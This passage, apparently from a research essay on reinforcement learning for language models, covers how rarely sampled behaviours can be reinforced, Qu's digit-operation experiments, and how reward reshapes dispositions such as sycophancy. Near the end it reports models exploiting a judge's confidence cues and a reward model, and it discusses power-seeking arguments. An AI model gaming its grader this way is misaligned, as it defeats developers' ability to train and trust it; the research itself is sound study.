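| One in a billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| One in a trillion | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

In a run of a million rollouts, reward can therefore reinforce the one-in-a-thousand behaviour, but it will almost certainly never act on the one-in-a-billion behaviour. The last column corresponds to one of the largest training efforts any developer has described. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first openly released model, puts the post-training total at more than 100 million rollouts. Using 100 times as many rollouts moves the limit only from about one in a million to about one in 100 million.

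A model rarely learns a new behaviour from a single success. In the puzzle world that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built, a training run needed about 35 groups of rollouts containing a successful example to have an even chance of learning a new move. If each group has 16 rollouts, a million rollouts would include about 990 groups with the one-in-a-thousand behaviour, but only about one with the one-in-a-million behaviour.

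It also matters whether the behaviour can occur on every prompt. Suppose the million rollouts cover 10,000 problems, with 100 rollouts for each. A general habit, such as admitting uncertainty, that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each rollout would appear about 1,000 times. A correct solution to one problem, with the same chance per rollout, would have only a 9.5% chance of appearing in that problem's 100 rollouts. By this calculation, reward has more opportunities to reinforce a rare habit than an equally rare solution.

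### How training moves the limit

The table holds the probability fixed, but training changes it, even for behaviour that the model never samples. In one run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of nine kinds of obstacle, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. The habit of switching tools after a failure had carried over from other obstacles, where the model had learned it.

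This result is consistent with the equal-updates argument. If the reward function had penalised the alternative tool on that one obstacle, the run would still have produced the 93-point rise, because no rollout would have triggered the penalty. Reward can therefore change behaviour that is never scored, but it cannot control the direction of that change.

Reflection ran into this problem when some of its training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too. The team changed the reward for those conversations to penalize padding and withholding an answer, and the unnecessary questions became less common. The habit had spread through shared parameters, but reward could act on it directly once it appeared in scored conversations.

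Each update also changes what the model samples next. Suppose practice on related tasks raises the chance of a behaviour from one in a billion to one in a million after the first 100,000 rollouts. The next 900,000 rollouts then have a 59% chance of including it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw gradual progress of this kind. When each training problem appeared eight times, the chance of a winning switch on new problems was 2.5 times as high after 100 steps. Restarting from the base model lost this progress. With the same total budget, 9 of 10 attempts succeeded as one continuous run, but only 3 of 10 succeeded when the researchers split the budget among eight restarts.

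The probability of a winning switch can also fall. Without repeated problems, it dropped to 0.7 of its starting value, and other runs have lost solutions that their starting models could find. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by drawing rollouts from an altered version of the model that shares its weights. It reports that when a model's few successes are concentrated on a few problems, ordinary training collapses towards those successes, and that sampling more varied successes can delay or prevent the collapse.

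Developers can also move the limit deliberately by giving partial credit, adding easier tasks or using demonstrations. The equal-updates argument still applies to the reinforcement learning that follows, but the model now samples different responses.

### Predicting the result before training

If the limit depends on what a model samples, a developer might be able to estimate it in advance. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things. (This is Anqi Qu, not the Qu who led *POPE*.) Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical sampling budget. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each necessary step when the prompt says which step to take. The two measurements suggest three situations:

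- **Amplification:** the model can do the steps and sometimes finds full solutions, so RL can make them more common.
- **Composition-limited:** it can do the steps but rarely combines them, so it may need partial rewards, easier problems or examples of combining.
- **Acquisition-limited:** it lacks both, and probably needs further training on the missing steps first.

If a model solves full problems but fails tests of the individual steps, Qu recommends checking the tests, because the model may be using another method or a memorised answer.

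The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Each test problem combined two to four operations and included both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of single-operation and combined examples, then trained each with GRPO for 150 updates. The verifier rewarded only solutions in which every step was right. The table shows single-try accuracy before and after GRPO, with the post-GRPO figures averaged over three runs.

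| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
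| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The two Qwen models performed operations F and G almost perfectly when tested on each separately, but they never combined them correctly before GRPO and did not learn to do so during it. With 100 combined examples, both models began to solve some problems, and GRPO then improved them substantially. It also raised pass@64, from 18.0% to 48.2% for Qwen3, so the trained model solved problems that its starting model had missed in 64 attempts.

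Gemma was an exception. After learning F and G separately, it failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, as the Qwen models did, yet GRPO raised its accuracy to 47.6%. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 tries. These rare successes may have been enough for learning to start. A developer would therefore need to measure how often the model already solves the training prompts, using enough samples to detect the rarest successes that training could build on.

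The tests of single steps were less useful. After fine-tuning on F and 300 combined examples, all three models scored at most 1% on G alone, yet they sometimes used G correctly within a full solution, and GRPO made them more accurate. The low scores were therefore poor evidence that the models lacked a necessary skill. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage improves predictions based on full-solution support. The experiments also cover only small models and one artificial task, so the framework has not been tested on mathematics or programming.

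### Ability and disposition

Qu's measurements concern ability rather than disposition. A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could do several things, such as whether it guesses or admits ignorance, writes briefly or at length, or asks before acting. A model that cannot find a certain proof in any practical number of tries may still show a wide range of dispositions. Reflection describes an influential idea that pretraining teaches a model many personas, and later training selects an assistant from among them. If so, training with reward has many alternatives to select from at the start.

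*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calculates how strong this selection is for the ideal KL-penalised update. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear.) A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the base model's responses that show it have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than those that don't. If the behaviour's starting probability is p, the size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), so the probability barely changes if the base model nearly always or almost never shows the behaviour.

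Suppose a behaviour appears in 20% of a model's responses, and the reward gives those responses ten times the weight of the others. The ideal update raises the behaviour's share to 71%. If the reward instead gives the other responses ten times the weight, the share falls to 2.4%. The same starting model can therefore end up showing the behaviour most of the time or almost never, depending on the reward. If the behaviour starts at one in a billion responses, the same two rewards change its share to one in 100 million and one in 10 billion, a difference nobody would notice.

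Reflection tested a related rule on actual training runs. It predicts how fast a behaviour's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), change during GRPO:

rate of change ≈ 2c × g × p(1 − p)

Here p is the behaviour's current share of responses, g measures how much better it scores than the alternatives, and c is a constant the team estimated from one completed run. When g is fixed, the rule gives the same slow start and sudden rise as the simple softmax model of DELTA's jump. When the method was applied to rewards, its predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs, compared with 0.46 for predictions from the pass@k ceiling alone. The rule also predicted whether unwanted habits would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using measurements taken before training. The team used such predictions to reduce excessive formatting and template-like answers.

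Reflection reports that its training on factual questions changed which questions the model attempted, without adding to the model's knowledge. A correct answer earned 1, declining to answer earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. The model rarely declined at first, so the team fine-tuned it on examples from an earlier version of the same model, about two-thirds of which declined to answer. GRPO then reduced confident errors, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer correctly stayed roughly stable. Raising the reward for declining to 0.8 should make the model decline more often, since answering would then have the higher expected reward only above an 80% chance of being right.

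Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a single reward can weaken a tendency in one situation and strengthen it in another. When a tool usually worked, their base models switched away from it 22% of the time after one failure and 56% of the time after two. RL lowered the first figure to 10% and raised the second to 77%, because switching earned more reward only after the second failure. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues note that one might have expected RL to strengthen the familiar choice, since it earned most of the rewards.

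### Why weak evidence for new abilities does not settle the matter

If RLVR only reweights responses that a model could already produce, it may add no abilities and still change the model's behaviour greatly. Weak evidence for new abilities is therefore not evidence that behaviour is hard to redirect. None of these sources states this conclusion, but it follows from the distinction between ability and disposition. Some of the evidence for reweighting also shows a large change in behaviour. In Zhou and Li's Countdown run, training made the opening tokens of many valid solutions about 90 times less likely.

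*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on four models in two training domains. RLVR improved accuracy while changing the models' safety and related behaviour much less than fine-tuning did. However, a reward for correct answers does little to favour either safe or unsafe behaviour, and Reflection's rule predicts that a habit with no effect on reward stays about as common as before. The comparison is therefore reassuring about side effects in those runs, but it does not show that a reward aimed at the same behaviour would fail to change it.

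Changes in behaviour can also come from the training problems instead of the reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained models that could already reason both forwards and backwards, and varied the share of problems that suited forward reasoning from 50% to 90%. The share of responses that reasoned forwards closely followed this share, and accuracy became nearly perfect in every case. The models were choosing the right method for each problem, but someone who only counted the methods could have concluded that training had given them a general preference for forward reasoning.

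Reward can strongly redirect a model towards behaviour that the grader scores highly but the developers did not intend. Reflection first graded factual answers on five levels, which distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. The model learned to exploit the way the judge inferred confidence from wording, and the team switched to three levels. An early version of Reflection's conversation training improved at first, then collapsed as the model exploited the reward model.

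The limits of exploration also weaken the power-seeking argument, as a simple calculation shows, although Turner and Tadepalli do not do it for this case. Suppose A contains one outcome and B contains 1,000, and an agent picks the outcome with the highest reward among those it can reach. If it can reach all 1,001, then across all the ways of assigning distinct rewards, it picks an outcome in B 1,000 times as often as the one in A. If it can reach only the outcome in A and two of those in B, the ratio falls to two to one, because the rewards for the other 998 outcomes do not affect its choice.

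The range of outcomes a model can reach depends on its abilities, whether they come from pretraining or RL. If pretraining has already taught a model to write programs and carry out long plans, reward may be able to direct those abilities to many ends without adding new abilities. An outcome that requires a plan the model never samples stays out of reach unless learning on other tasks, or help from the developer, makes that plan more likely.
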